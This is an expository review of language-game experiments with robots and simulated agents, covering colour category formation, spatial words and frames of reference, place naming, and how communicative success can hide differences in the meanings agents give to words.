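A more serious gap is that they do not report communicative success for agents that learn categories first and words afterwards. They argue that such agents would fail because their categories diverge too much, but it is unclear how much divergence is too much, and several critics complained that the article never defines "sufficiently shared". Experiments by Botoko Ekila and colleagues showed that agents can choose the same tomato even if they store different values for "red". Two agents with rather different categories may also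 pick the same chip if the four chips in view are far apart in colour.

A direct test would freeze the categories of the individual learners, let them attach words to those categories, and count how often the hearer identifies the topic. If they did nearly as well as the culturalist agents, communication would not depend on the added similarity that language produces. The present results show that language makes categories more similar, but not whether communication needs that similarity.

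### Did each theory get a fair program?

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the colour study with more than two dozen commentaries. Many commentators object that the programs misrepresent the theories.

The nativist program drew the most criticism. Steels and Belpaeme describe it as an extreme version of nativism, since the genes contain finished colour categories. Vilarroya replies that genes code for proteins, and that an ability such as colour perception emerges from a long process of development. Satterfield points out that nativists also accept a role for experience and maturation. For example, a child who never hears a language will not learn to speak one.

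The finding that evolved categories differ between populations is especially fragile. Each simulated population evolved from its own random start, while human populations inherited their colour vision from common ancestors who lived long before language. Bódog and colleagues propose a better simulation, in which one large population first evolves categories tied to the red–green and yellow–blue dimensions of colour vision, then splits into groups that develop their own words. These words could subdivide the inherited categories but not erase them. The groups would presumably share their main categories, so this version of nativism predicts the opposite of what the original program produced.

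The comparison of speeds also depends on the program. Wang and Gong note that separate parameters control the rates of evolution and cultural learning, and that nobody has shown how to put the two rates on a common scale. Steels and Belpaeme convert 20 generations into at least 400 years for humans, but Huyck and Mitchell answer that fruit flies could go through 20 generations in 20 days. They also criticise the evolutionary algorithm, which had a tiny population and no crossover (the mixing of genes from two parents), and expect a more conventional one to do better.

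Huyck and Mitchell offer a stronger argument against inherited colour vocabularies in humans. They point out that someone born into one language group but raised in another learns the second group's colour categories. This argument doesn't depend on a simulation or its parameters. It does not refute the milder nativism of Bódog and colleagues, though, because people might inherit a few basic categories and learn the rest.

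Critics of the empiricist program disagreed about which way it was biased. Hampton thinks it gave the agents too little information. People see colours on objects. Lemons are usually yellow, blood is red, and a poisonous mushroom may also have a distinctive shape or smell. These associations could help people arrive at the same colour boundaries without discussing them, but an agent that receives isolated pixels can't use such associations.

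Davidoff and Luzzatti argue that the program gave the agents too much by providing a device for forming categories around typical colours. They doubt that people have one that works without words. Their evidence comes from patients who lost the ability to name colours after brain damage. One patient, LEW, tried to sort colours by taking a sample and looking for an identical one. When he found none, he reluctantly added the closest colour and repeated the procedure, sometimes until all the samples were in one group. He could still sort pictures of animals into British and foreign ones, so he had not lost the ability to categorise in general.

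LEW's behaviour resembles an old philosophical puzzle. Light at 620 nanometres looks the same as light at 619.9, which looks the same as light at 619.8. Anyone who groups two colours whenever they look the same can continue in this way from red to blue. Davidoff and Luzzatti think only something like a word can stop the process. The puzzle never arose for the simulated learners, because their chips were far apart and their networks always produced a winner.

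The two criticisms cannot both be right about how much correction is needed, but either would change the result. If Hampton is right, a better empiricist agent would share more of its categories with others, but if Davidoff and Luzzatti are right, a realistic one would share fewer, or form no stable categories at all. The experiment is therefore evidence against only the form of individual learning that Steels and Belpaeme programmed.

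The culturalist program had its own advantages. After a failure, the speaker always pointed out the right chip, and the hearer always understood which one was meant. Wang and Gong compare this to mind-reading. Vogt and Smith, whose commentary discusses how slowly children learn colour words, cite an estimate that children need more than 1,000 trials to learn "red", "green" and "yellow". They also report that agents in their own unpublished simulations ended up with much more varied categories when they learned without corrections. Words therefore coordinate categories less well when feedback is poor.

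Wachtler objects instead that the simulated colour space has no natural divisions, so almost any link between agents will make their categories more alike, and it is "almost trivial" that language does so. He is right that the direction of the effect is unsurprising, but it is less obvious that single words and pointing are enough to produce it. The agents' success also shows that the culturalist account is at least coherent.

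All three programs share some assumptions, so comparing the programs cannot test them. Every agent classifies by colour because colour is all it perceives. Van Brakel imagines a population whose words mean something like "very bright", "dark", "ripe" and "overripe", and suggests that these people could learn to communicate with a population that uses colour words. If he is right, the idea of colour as a separate subject is a cultural product, and the designers gave it to every agent in advance.

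### Words and images in a robot dog

AIBO, the robot dog that learned names for objects from a person, worked with whole objects instead of individual pixels and had to handle the different images an object produces as it turns or moves into shadow. It stored these images under the words it heard. According to Steels, every game gave it either a new view of a familiar kind of object or the first example of a new kind.

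*AIBO's First Words* (Steels and Kaplan, 2001) compared this method with unsupervised clustering, in which an algorithm groups images by similarity without hearing any words. The clusters did not correspond to the objects the person named. The algorithm could put views of the same toy in different clusters and group views of different toys together. Steels and Kaplan concluded that the robot needed language to form categories it could use in communication.

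The comparison supports a limited version of this conclusion. The robot learned from the person's words which images belonged together, and the test then checked whether its categories agreed with those words. A method that never receives this information starts at a disadvantage. The result shows that the images alone did not yield the person's categories, but an empiricist could reasonably ask for a learner with better information.

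Movement might provide such information. The later QRIO robots learned that two views belonged to one object by watching it move. An AIBO that tracked the ball as it rolled might have grouped its images much better than one that received them in no order. Comparing the AIBO that tracked the ball with the word-guided one would be a fairer test of whether language is necessary.

The AIBO study also differs from the colour experiments in that it had one learner and one teacher, whose concepts were fixed. As an acquisition experiment, it can show that a learner benefits from words, but not how a population comes to share concepts that no one had before.

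Steels concludes from the AIBO games that "any kind of concept acquisition can be used" in a language game, since AIBO could play without the Talking Heads' discrimination trees. If so, a robot's success in a game is little evidence of which kind it used. To decide between theories, researchers need a measure on which the methods give different results, such as how similar the agents' categories become or how well they match those of people.

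### Do the agents resemble people?

Webster and Kay raised the clearest challenge from human data. In the simulations with language, agents in the same population had almost identical categories, and different populations had very different ones. Webster and Kay argue that people show the opposite pattern. They used the World Color Survey, which covers 110 unwritten languages with an average of 24 speakers each, and looked at which chips people chose as the best examples of colours close to English "red", "green", "blue" and "yellow".

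Speakers of the same language differed from each other much more than the averages for different languages did. Other studies found equally large differences within a language. The wavelengths that speakers choose as pure green span more than 80 nanometres, so one person's pure green may be another's pure yellow or blue.

Averages vary less than individuals, but this explains only part of the contrast. For the hue of "green", the language averages had a variance of 3.01, compared with 0.96 if the survey had mixed speakers of all languages at random. The excess of about 2 is a rough measure of how much the languages differ. With 24 speakers per language, a variance of 0.96 in the averages implies a variance of about 23 among individuals (24 × 0.96). By this estimate, differences between languages account for less than a tenth of the variation in people's choices, and the same holds for the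 other three colours. Language has a detectable influence on which hues people choose, but a much weaker one than in the simulation.

Steels and Belpaeme can answer that they set out to design robots and took no position on human beings. They also say that explaining the similarities between human languages would require adding more facts about the body and environment to the model. This is a fair defence of the engineering, but it means the culturalist agents' success is not evidence that people acquire colour categories in the same way.

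Other human evidence supports a role for language. Davidoff and Luzzatti describe a study of English children and Himba children, whose language has five colour terms. Before they learned colour words, both groups tended to confuse navy blue with purple, which looks similar. Afterwards, the Himba children confused navy blue with black, which has the same name in their language, and the English children confused it with royal blue. Because the study followed children as they learned the words, it is more direct evidence about causation than a comparison of adult vocabularies.

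Sometimes the same facts seem to support both sides. Many colour-blind people can't tell certain reds from certain greens, yet they use the same basic colour words as everyone else. Wachtler infers that language does not shape perceptual categories, because if it did, these people would constantly struggle to adjust, and many don't discover their condition until someone tests their eyes. Bimler infers that language must contribute something, because colour-blind people know that red and green are opposites even though the two look alike to them.

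The two commentators probably mean different things by "concept". Wachtler means the way a person's visual system divides up colours, and Bimler means what a person knows about how colours are related. A simulated agent uses a single set of categories for both, so the colour experiment cannot separate the two meanings.

### Adding the limits of human eyesight

Webster and Kay's objection leaves culturalists to explain why languages that developed far apart divide colours in similar ways if each community settles on categories through its own conversations. Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2010) looked for an answer in *Modeling the Emergence of Universality in Color Naming Patterns* by adding one fact about human vision to a language game.

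In the *category game*, colours are points on a single scale of hue, and agents start with no categories or words. The speaker and hearer see a few hues, one of which is the topic. If the topic and another hue fall into the same category, the speaker divides the category between them. The speaker then names the topic's category, and the hearer guesses which hue it means. After a failure, the hearer learns which hue was the topic. The agents then update their words for that category by the rules of the minimal naming game.

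People can detect smaller differences in hue in some parts of the spectrum than in others. The smallest difference someone can detect is called the *just noticeable difference*. Baronchelli and colleagues ran many separate populations in which this limit varied with hue as it does in humans, and compared them with populations in which it was the same for every hue.

No two populations developed exactly the same vocabulary, but those with human limits resembled one another more than those with a constant limit did. Baronchelli and colleagues then applied a statistical test that researchers had used to show that the languages in the World Color Survey are more alike than chance would predict. The strength of this tendency in the simulations closely matched its strength in the survey.

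This comparison avoids several problems of the colour experiment. The two groups of agents use the same learning rule and differ only in their eyesight, so a difference in the results can't come from one theory having a better program. The comparison also explains how cultural learning could produce both variety and similarity. The agents inherit no categories, but their eyesight makes some divisions more likely than others, and each population settles on its own set of categories through conversation. This is a culturalist process with an inherited bias, which neither a strict nativist nor a strict culturalist would have proposed.

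Agreement with the survey does not prove that eyesight is the cause in humans, because other biases can have similar effects. In Bleys's experiments, agents came closer to English colour naming because they learned from toys and boxes instead of random chips. The chemistry of common dyes or the colours of ripe fruit might also push separate communities towards the same categories. Jameson also warns that starting a model from a standard human colour space already fixes much of what its agents can distinguish, so some resemblance to people is to be expected. The survey test measures only how tightly the vocabularies cluster, so a model could match that number while putting its categories in the wrong places.

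The category game also leaves half of Webster and Kay's challenge unanswered. It gives every agent the same eyesight, so it does not explain why speakers of one language disagree so much about which green is the best example. Jameson suggests building populations whose members perceive colour differently, including some who are colour-blind. If such agents kept a common vocabulary while disagreeing about the best examples as widely as people do, they would match the survey where the earlier culturalist agents failed.

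## Can games test accounts of spatial language?

Words like "left", "near" and "north" are a harder test of grounding than colour words because a robot can't decide whether they fit an object by measuring that object alone. If Mary calls the salt white, a guest across the table will agree, but if she says it is to the left of the water, the guest sees it on the right, and neither is mistaken.

The robot also needs a *landmark*, which is the thing it measures from. For directions, it needs a *frame of reference* as well, which fixes where the angles start. *The evolution of grounded spatial language* (Spranger, 2016) distinguishes three frames. An *intrinsic* frame starts from the landmark's own front, as when "in front of the car" means near the headlights. A *relative* frame depends on a viewer, so "in front of the tree" means between the tree and the viewer. An *absolute* frame uses a fixed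 direction in the surroundings, such as magnetic north.

In one of Spranger's scenes, the speaker said the German phrase for "the block in front of the box", which could refer to three blocks. One was at the box's own front, one was in front of it from the speaker's viewpoint, and one was in front of it from the hearer's. The hearer calculated how clearly each reading singled out a block and got 0.26, 0.51 and 0.08, respectively. It correctly chose the reading from the speaker's viewpoint.

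Languages also differ in the frames they use. *Grounded Lexicon Acquisition* gives the example of Tzeltal, a Mayan language whose speakers rely on features of the landscape where English speakers would say "front" or "back". A theory of spatial language therefore has to explain how a learner discovers which frame a word belongs to and how a community settles on a frame. Robots face a further difficulty because two robots never measure quite the same angles and distances.

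### Taking the other robot's viewpoint

*Perspective alignment in spatial language* describes an experiment in which two AIBO robot dogs wandered around until they could see each other and an orange ball. An experimenter pushed the ball with a stick, and the speaker described the movement in a way that set it apart from earlier ones. Five software agents, which started with no words or categories, took turns using the two bodies.

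When both agents saw the scene through the same camera, communicative success rose to about 90%, with a vocabulary of about ten words. When each agent had its own camera, success never reached 10%. The researchers then gave the agents a way to estimate where the other robot was and calculate how the scene would look from there. Success returned to about 90%, even though these calculations were rough.

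The speaker did not indicate whose viewpoint it was using, so the hearer had to try both. In another version, agents could invent words for the viewpoint. "Gugita tenafa", for example, meant roughly "leftward from your viewpoint". The hearer then had to do far fewer calculations.

The drop in success from 90% to under 10% is clear evidence that viewpoint matters, because the agents were otherwise the same. The recovery is harder to interpret. A game counted as a success if the hearer found the description true of the latest movement and not of earlier ones. When two robots face each other, a ball that rolls to the left of one rolls to the right of the other, so a hearer that tries both viewpoints might accept the word for either direction. The version with words for viewpoints is a stricter test, since "gugita" specifies which viewpoint to use. Success there was somewhat lower at first, because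 the agents had more to learn, but reached a similar level over a longer series of games.

### Learning "left" from a tutor

Spranger's *Grounded Lexicon Acquisition* examined how a robot learns spatial words from another robot, leaving out the problem of viewpoint to do so. The tutor knew the English words and always chose them from the learner's viewpoint. The learner began with no spatial words or categories. The games used recordings of more than 800 scenes, each seen by two Sony humanoids in an office, and the topic was always a block. The agents took the roles of speaker and hearer at random, so the learner had to try speaking from the start.

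The tutor could teach three kinds of words:

- *Proximal* words ("near", "far") depend on distance.
- *Projective* words ("front", "back", "left", "right") depend on the angle from the robot's own front.
- *Absolute* words ("north", "south", "east", "west") depend on the angle from a fixed direction, for which Spranger used a marker on the wall.

Each category has a prototype, which is a typical angle or distance, and a width σ. The similarity between an object and a category is

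similarity = exp(−*d* / 2σ)

where *d* is the difference between the object's angle or distance and the prototype. The speaker picks the category that fits the topic well and the other objects badly. The hearer picks the object most similar to the category it has stored for the word.

Suppose the tutor's prototype for "left" is 90° with a width of 0.4, and the tutor estimates that two blocks lie at 80° and 30° from the learner's front. Converting the differences from the prototype to radians gives similarities of 0.80 for the first block and 0.27 for the second, so "left" is a good description of the first. The learner has encountered the word only once, for a block at 70°, so its prototype is 70° with the narrow starting width of 0.1. It measures the two blocks at 75° and 35°, which gives similarities of 0.65 and 0.05. It chooses the correct block even though its prototype is off by 20°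 and its category is much too narrow.

After each successful use of a word, the learner recalculates the prototype from the examples it remembers. It can't simply average the angles. If it has encountered "front" once for a block at 20° and once for a block at 350°, the ordinary average is 185°, which is behind the robot. The learner instead averages the sines and cosines separately and converts the result back into an angle:

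prototype = atan2(mean of the sines, mean of the cosines)

In this example, the answer is 5°, as it should be. The learner also adjusts the width towards the spread of its examples. (The formula as printed would move the width away from the spread, presumably because of a sign error, since the text and the plotted categories show the opposite.)

Spranger ran the experiment 25 times, with 250 games per run. After about 25 games, the learner had adopted all four projective words and was communicating well. Two tutors playing each other on the same recordings succeeded in about 98% of games. Because their categories were identical, the remaining failures presumably came from differences in their measurements. The learner's categories continued to approach the tutor's long after it was communicating well.

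The learner also picked up "near" and "far", but the distances it associated with them differed from the tutor's. The tutor's prototype for "far" was 2,000 millimetres. Spranger notes that no object in the scenes was more than about 1,500 millimetres away, so the learner could not have learned the tutor's value by practising in that office.

These results show that pointing and feedback are enough for a robot to learn spatial words without access to the tutor's categories or measurements. But the learner had considerable prior knowledge. It knew that the tutor was using its viewpoint, and in each of these experiments it also knew which kind of word to expect.

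### A word that could mean "right" or "east"

Spranger then removed part of this head start by letting the tutor mix different kinds of words. When the learner met a new word, it built one candidate category of each kind around the topic. It scored each candidate by taking its similarity to the topic and subtracting its highest similarity to any other object. Botoko Ekila and colleagues later used a similar score to choose words. The learner kept the highest-scoring candidate, on the assumption that a helpful speaker would choose the most distinctive description. In one scene, the word was "near". The proximal candidate scored 0.32 and the other two scored 0.1 each, so the learner chose correctly. The method worked when the tutor combined proximal words with either projective or absolute ones.

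The score cannot distinguish projective from absolute words, as the tie at 0.1 suggests. Suppose the wall marker is 40° to the left of the learner's front. A block at 90° from the learner's front is then at 50° from the marker. Every other block's angle also falls by 40°, so the blocks are just as far apart as before. The learner centres both candidates on the topic and gives them the same width, so both must get the same score. A single scene therefore cannot show whether the tutor meant "left" or "west", however accurately the robot measures it.

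When the tutor used both systems in German, success levelled off at about 80%. The learner stored "westlich" (west) as a projective word and "rechts" (right) as an absolute one. Spranger solved the problem by making all the agents prefer absolute categories whenever the wall marker was available. The learner then acquired both systems, but only because this preference let it predict which frame the tutor would use.

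People must have other ways to tell these words apart. The model left out two facts that Spranger points out: English speakers seldom use "north" for things within reach, and learning the word involves understanding compasses or the position of the sun.

A robot might also find the answer by comparing scenes. If it turns around, the things on its left change, but the things to the west stay the same. A learner that kept both candidate meanings could see which one continued to fit. Spranger's learner could not do this because it discarded the losing candidates immediately.

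Another of his experiments suggests that comparing scenes could work. He gave the learner categories that recorded both distance and angle, without telling it which one mattered. Over many games, the category for "links" (left) came to cover many distances but only a narrow range of angles. The learner had found out that the word was about direction, although its success was slightly lower than with separate categories. Spranger did not try the same approach with projective and absolute angles.

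### Which spatial words does a population invent?

In Spranger's formation experiments, ten agents started with no spatial words or categories, always used a box as the landmark, and played 10,000 games per run. They developed a working vocabulary whether he gave them the means to form projective, absolute or proximal categories. Projective vocabularies also formed in populations of up to 100 agents.

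When a scene contained two objects, on average about 120° apart as seen from the box, the agents often needed only three projective categories. They needed many more when scenes contained about five objects on average. Separate populations that saw the same scenes invented different words but fairly similar categories, with an average similarity of 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical.

The agents formed about three categories, pointing in whatever directions were useful in the scenes, rather than the four directions at right angles that German has. Something besides the need to tell objects apart must therefore explain the human pattern, and the obvious candidate is the body, which has a front, a back and two sides. As with colour, a realistic model would probably need to combine conversation with facts about the body.

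Spranger also gave agents a choice between an intrinsic and an absolute frame of reference. Each frame had a score that rose when using it led to success. Half the scenes suited both frames. When the other half suited only the absolute frame, all 25 populations chose it and used it even in scenes where the intrinsic frame would have worked equally well. When the other half suited only the intrinsic frame, the intrinsic frame prevailed.

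When the remaining scenes were evenly divided, the agents kept using both frames, and success fell to about 80%. Sometimes one agent invented a word for an absolute direction and another took it to mean an intrinsic one, the same confusion that made the learner fail with "rechts" and "westlich".

These experiments support the idea that the surroundings can influence which frame a community adopts. There is some evidence that surroundings influence human speakers too. People who played a communication game on a virtual mountain slope used more language tied to the landscape than people who played it in a virtual forest. The robots' surroundings were much simpler, though, since the experimenter decided which scenes had a usable wall marker or a box with a front.

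When Spranger added the relative frame, it won in every condition, with 100% communicative success, and the scores of the other two frames fell to zero. A relative frame needs only a landmark and a viewer, so it works in scenes where the others fail. This result fits human languages less well, since Spranger cites findings that English speakers prefer intrinsic frames to relative ones. One possible reason is that keeping track of a viewpoint takes effort. He left effort out of the model because he would have had to invent a number for it, so the experiment explains why relative frames might arise but not why people often prefer another.

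Human languages also let speakers use more than one frame or landmark. Spranger therefore compared agents that had to agree tacitly on a landmark with agents that could name the box, the speaker or the hearer as the landmark. The agents that could name the landmark were more successful, especially in complicated scenes, because they didn't have to settle on one way of describing a scene.

### Meaning as a program

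Words for landmarks create a new problem, because the same words can combine in different ways. In German, "der linke Block" means "the left block", while "links des Blockes" means "to the left of the block". For the first phrase, the hearer has to choose among several blocks, while for the second it has to find a block and then look to the left of it. A list of the concepts in each phrase would miss this difference, because both lists would contain "left" and "block".

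Spranger represents the difference with Incremental Recruitment Language (IRL), the part of the Babel toolkit in which a meaning is a program the hearer can run on its world model. The words supply concepts such as "left", and the grammar shows which operations to perform and how to connect them. Wittgenstein similarly described his shopkeeper's response to a phrase as a series of actions.

Spranger and colleagues used IRL for sentences about movement, including the one about a block crossing a red patch on the floor. They first defined what counts as crossing. A block moves *into* a region if it approaches the region and goes from being separate from it, to partly overlapping it, to lying completely inside it. Their rule for "across" combines "into" with "out of". Leaving out the direction of movement, it is:

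across(*B*, *R*, *I*) if moves(*B*, *I*₁) and into(*B*, *R*, *I*₂) and out of(*B*, *R*, *I*₃)

Here *B* is the block, *R* is the region, and each *I* is a stretch of time. The crossing *I* must take place during the movement *I*₁, begin with the entry *I*₂ and end with the exit *I*₃. This correctly excludes a block that stops inside the region or only touches a corner of it. It also excludes a block that slides over a strip narrower than itself, because the block is never completely inside the strip. But most English speakers would probably say that this block had moved across.

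To interpret "the yellow block moves across the red region", the hearer runs a program with roughly these steps:

1. Retrieve the two scenes it has just watched.
2. Find the blocks and regions, and pick out the yellow block and the red region.
3. Find the movements in which the yellow block is the thing that moves.
4. Consider the path of each movement, not just where it starts or ends.
5. Keep the movements whose path goes across the red region.

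If only one scene contains such a movement, the hearer picks that scene. The speaker starts from the scene it has chosen and combines operations until it finds a program that fits that scene but not the other.

Fluid Construction Grammar (FCG) then turns the program into a sentence, and the hearer uses the same rules to turn it back into a program. The grammar has more than 70 constructions. Some link a concept to a word, such as the colour category yellow to "yellow". Others determine the word's role from how the program uses it. For example, "yellow" is an adjective when the program uses it to filter blocks, but could be a noun elsewhere. A third group combines words into phrases and fixes their order.

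The robots produced and understood the right sentences, but Spranger and colleagues tested them only on the scenes described in their paper and acknowledge that the system needs systematic testing on more scenes. The researchers also wrote the definitions, the operations and the grammar themselves, so the robots learned none of these. The simulated robot of Tinker and colleagues (2025) learned to carry out commands such as "push left", but it had no definition of movement that a researcher could inspect in the same way.

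Spranger's book contains a better test of what grammar contributes. He wrote a grammar for German phrases about where objects are, and compared agents that had the whole grammar with agents that had only its words. Hearers with the grammar rarely had to consider more than one interpretation of a phrase, while those without it had to consider more than six on average. The agents without grammar still communicated successfully in well over 70% of games, and in almost 90% in one set of scenes, because the hearer could often work out from the scene which interpretation was most plausible.

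Much of the information came from the scene itself, so a robot that succeeds in a simple game may be relying on very little grammar. Grammar helped more when scenes contained more objects and the robots' viewpoints differed more.

Spranger also tested whether agents could invent grammatical markers. He gave them a working vocabulary and four ways to interpret each phrase: intrinsic, absolute, relative to the speaker and relative to the hearer. When a speaker detected that its phrase could refer to more than one object, it added a new syllable to show which interpretation it had used. For example, one agent used "bo" to mark the intrinsic interpretation. The populations ended up with one marker for each interpretation, and success rose to nearly 100%.

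This supports the claim that the need to avoid misunderstandings can produce grammar. The result covers only a small part of grammar, however, because the agents did not have to develop word order or anything like German case endings. They also started with the words and the four interpretations. Spranger writes that no single experiment yet leads from the first spatial words to grammar.

### Naming places on separate maps

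All these games concern things the robots can see in front of them. A word like "kitchen" is different because a robot can't perceive a whole place the way it perceives a block. In *The Formation, Generative Power, and Evolution of Toponyms*, Schulz, Prasser and colleagues argue that the concept of a place requires knowledge of how locations relate to one another. The robot has to build this knowledge by moving around.

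*Lingodroids* (Schulz, Wyeth and Wiles, 2011) describes robots that each build their own map and need social interaction to give their words a shared meaning. The robots, also called Lingodroids, invent names for places and can test a name by going to the place separately and seeing whether they meet.

Two robots can share the experience of being in the same place when they use a name, but they can't check the name by comparing coordinates. If they start mapping a building from different rooms, one might record the kitchen as three metres east of its starting point and the other as five metres west. Both records are correct, but neither is useful to the other robot.

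Having two robots meet at a named place is a demanding test of the name, because robots that drive to random parts of a building will seldom meet, whereas a hearer guessing between two blocks will be right half the time. The test also makes the robot use the word to guide an action, which is part of what Steels requires of a grounded representation. It is less informative about where a place ends, since two robots might meet in the kitchen doorway even if one uses the name for the whole kitchen and the other uses it only for the doorway.

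Place names also avoid the hardest part of Spranger's task. A kitchen stays where it is when a robot turns around, so the robots don't need to agree on a viewpoint. A learner that knows it is hearing a place name also doesn't have to work out which frame of reference the word belongs to. By 2016, however, work on the Lingodroids had also turned to cross-situational learning, which relies on comparing scenes in a way that might have helped Spranger's learner tell "right" from "east".

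## Does success in a game show that the agents share a meaning?

In most language games, a round counts as a success whenever the hearer picks the right topic, even if the two agents mean different things by the word. For example, two robots that meet in a kitchen doorway may still disagree about where the kitchen ends.

A speaker and a hearer can succeed in a game even when they mean very different things by the same word. In an experiment with the Talking Heads cameras, agents used the word "tisame" both for "very light" and for "medium right", a band just to the right of the middle. In one situation, both descriptions fitted the topic and nothing else in the context. Steels points out that a speaker who meant "very light" and a hearer who understood "medium right" would succeed every time they talked about that object. They could not discover the difference, because neither had access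 to the other's categories.

Failure is an unreliable sign too: the game with "puxedu" failed although both agents understood the word as "green".

### How a misunderstanding starts and why it can last

In game 128 of the series between two cameras, the topic was the leftmost of three shapes. The speaker measured its horizontal position as 0.03, compared with 0.15 and 0.33 for the others, and coined "bagaxe" to mean "very left". The same rectangle appeared wider in the hearer's camera image, so area was the hearer's most salient channel, and the hearer stored "bagaxe" as "large". Both descriptions were true, since the topic had the largest area of the three even in the speaker's measurements. The agents would therefore have succeeded if they had used the word again in the same scene, despite giving it different meanings.

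At game 200, the agents' vocabulary did not include "bagaxe", and they had other words for "very left" and "large". Some misunderstandings last much longer because success reinforces them. In a simulation with ten agents, one speaker used "wixizode" to mean "tall" when describing a square that was both taller and larger than the circle next to it. The hearer took the word to mean "large" and also chose the square.

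After such a game, the speaker strengthens "tall" as the meaning of the word. The hearer strengthens "large" and weakens any other meaning it has stored, including "tall". This weakening, called lateral inhibition, normally removes ambiguity, but here it weakens the meaning the speaker intended. The population was also divided over a related word, "texiraxi", which seven agents mainly understood as "tall" and three as "large". Steels explains that the scenes did not separate the two properties often enough.

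A new scene can end such a stalemate. In a run with 20 agents and real cameras, "va" became the usual word for a certain object. By about game 1,000 it had three stable meanings: a shade of blue, a very low level of red, and a band on the vertical scale. Each singled out the object, so none caused failures. Around game 3,000, a new scene appeared in which one of these meanings no longer singled out the object. The vertical meaning disappeared, and the very low level of red became the dominant meaning.

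The rival meanings had coexisted for about 2,000 games, and the agents' success had not revealed them. The new scene explains why the vertical meaning disappeared, but not why red overtook blue, since Steels describes no scene that distinguished those two meanings.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers therefore measure coherence separately from success. The simplest measure is *lexical coherence*, the share of agents that prefer the most popular word for a meaning, averaged over all meanings. In a simulation with 20 agents and 20 ready-made meanings, every agent preferred "dato" for "dark" after 3,000 games, but only half preferred "koti" for "square". The average over all 20 meanings was 0.835.

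Low lexical coherence does not have to mean that agents misunderstand each other. An American who says "sidewalk" can still understand a British speaker who says "pavement". Steels therefore uses separate measures for the links between words, meanings and *referents* (a referent is an object in a particular context). The following example uses words that agents applied to the "tisame" object, but the numbers are invented. Suppose speakers refer to the object 20 times:

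| Word | Speaker means "very light" | Speaker means "medium right" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| katapu | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| tisame | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| wobo | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Three of the measures work as follows:

- *Meaning-to-word coherence* falls when a meaning has synonyms. The most common word for "very light" accounts for 6 of 8 uses, and the most common word for "medium right" for 9 of 12. Both shares are 0.75, so the average is 0.75.
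- *Word-to-meaning coherence* falls when words are ambiguous. "Katapu" and "wobo" each have one meaning and score 1. The main meaning of "tisame" accounts for 6 of 9 uses, or 0.67. The average is 0.89.
- *Referent-to-meaning coherence* falls when agents conceptualise the same object in different ways. The most common meaning accounts for 12 of 20 uses, so the score is 0.60.

The agents could succeed in every game, since both meanings lead to the same object. The score of 0.89 is also misleadingly high, because it gives "katapu" and "tisame" equal weight although speakers used "katapu" far less. If hearers also understood "tisame" as "very light" two-thirds of the time, regardless of what the speaker meant, the two agents would have different meanings in 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 of the games with that word.

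Steels also measures how consistently a meaning picks out the same referent. Higher coherence of this kind is not always better, because a useful category like "left" applies to many different objects and should score low.

In one run with ten agents, discriminative success came close to 100% over 5,000 games, while referent-to-meaning coherence reached only about 75%. Agents could nearly always single out the topic, but they often used different categories to do it. If the most common category accounts for 75% of uses, two uses picked at random would match at most 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Steels describes these as discrimination games, which do not require a hearer, so the result does not measure how often agents misunderstood each other.

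Loetzsch found a similar gap in games that did have a hearer. The agents used scenes recorded by two QRIO robots and could link each word to several categories, each with its own certainty score. The hearer chose the object that best matched the whole combination, so agents could use a word for an object that matched it only partly. One word at first meant roughly "thin" and eventually meant "thin, low, bright and red".

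Ten agents reached about 90% communicative success in this way. After a few hundred games, they were succeeding more than half the time, but their lexicon coherence stayed negative for about the first 2,000 games and then rose slowly. Spranger's learner also communicated well long before its spatial categories matched the tutor's.

Tolerating disagreement helped here. When Loetzsch instead made fixed meanings compete, as in the Talking Heads experiment, agents using the robots' recordings succeeded in at most 60% of games with discrimination trees and 70% with prototypes. Games often failed when the two agents used very similar categories, and many succeeded when they used very different ones, so the agents raised and lowered the scores of the wrong links.

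Loetzsch could not reproduce the Talking Heads results with these robots and suspects that perceptual differences played no role in the original experiment. They played some role, since they caused the confusion over "bagaxe" and "puxedu", but they may well have been smaller between two cameras side by side than between two robots in an office.

### Names for objects or names for views?

The same problem arises for names in the *Proper Naming Game*, in which QRIO robots named 15 objects. The agents communicated well even though they gave separate names to different views of one object.

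The mistake came from how the agents decided what counted as an individual. Each agent stored typical views of objects, linked each view to an individual, and linked the individual to a name. It created a new individual when two objects in a scene matched the same stored view best, because two objects seen side by side cannot be the same one. After someone laid an object down, it could look so different that it matched a view the agent had linked to another individual.

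This rule can also cause the opposite mistake. Loetzsch gives the example of an orange cube and a red cube of the same size that never appear together. An agent would probably treat them as one object whose colour varies. It could then use one name for both and still succeed in every game, because only one of them is ever in view.

When the robots tracked objects as they moved, the robots discovered, for example, that "valiba" and "dazere" named two views of the same thing. Loetzsch also used the names as evidence, so an agent could link two stored individuals when it learned the same name for both.

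Even the correct total of 15 individuals, which the agents reached with tracking, is not conclusive, because an agent that merged the two cubes and split another object in two would also reach 15. A more informative test would check which views each agent had linked, or whether it still recognised a "valiba" after someone laid it on its side.

Loetzsch concludes that proper names have a much more complex meaning than simulated naming games suggest. Even on robots, a game may never test whether an agent treats an object as the same one after its appearance changes.

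### When opposite meanings work perfectly

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which agents could coordinate without understanding each other. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The receiver, in a separate environment, has to open or close a switch. Each colour has one correct action, but the agents don't know which. Both agents get a reward of 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one, and neither sees what the other saw or did.

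Suppose red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. Agent A sends "x" for red, and agent B opens the switch. When B is the sender, it sends "x" for green, and A closes the switch. Every game succeeds, yet A would wrongly close the switch if it received its own signal for red. Kondylidis and colleagues call a game a *successful misunderstanding* when the agents receive the reward although the sender would have responded to the signal differently.

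A third agent makes this arrangement unstable. If C receives "x" from both A and B, it should open the switch for A and close it for B, but it cannot tell which of them sent the signal. Three agents who all play one another can therefore succeed every time only if each gives a signal the same meaning when receiving it as when sending it.

Kondylidis and colleagues tested this with simple learners that kept a running total of the rewards for each use of a signal. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 games to learn and another 10,000 after a change of partners:

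| Agents during learning | Average reward | Successful misunderstandings | Change of partners | Average reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 51% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three, all playing one another | 0.99 | 2% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three, two of whom never play each other | 0.99 | 50% | All three play one another | 0.71 |

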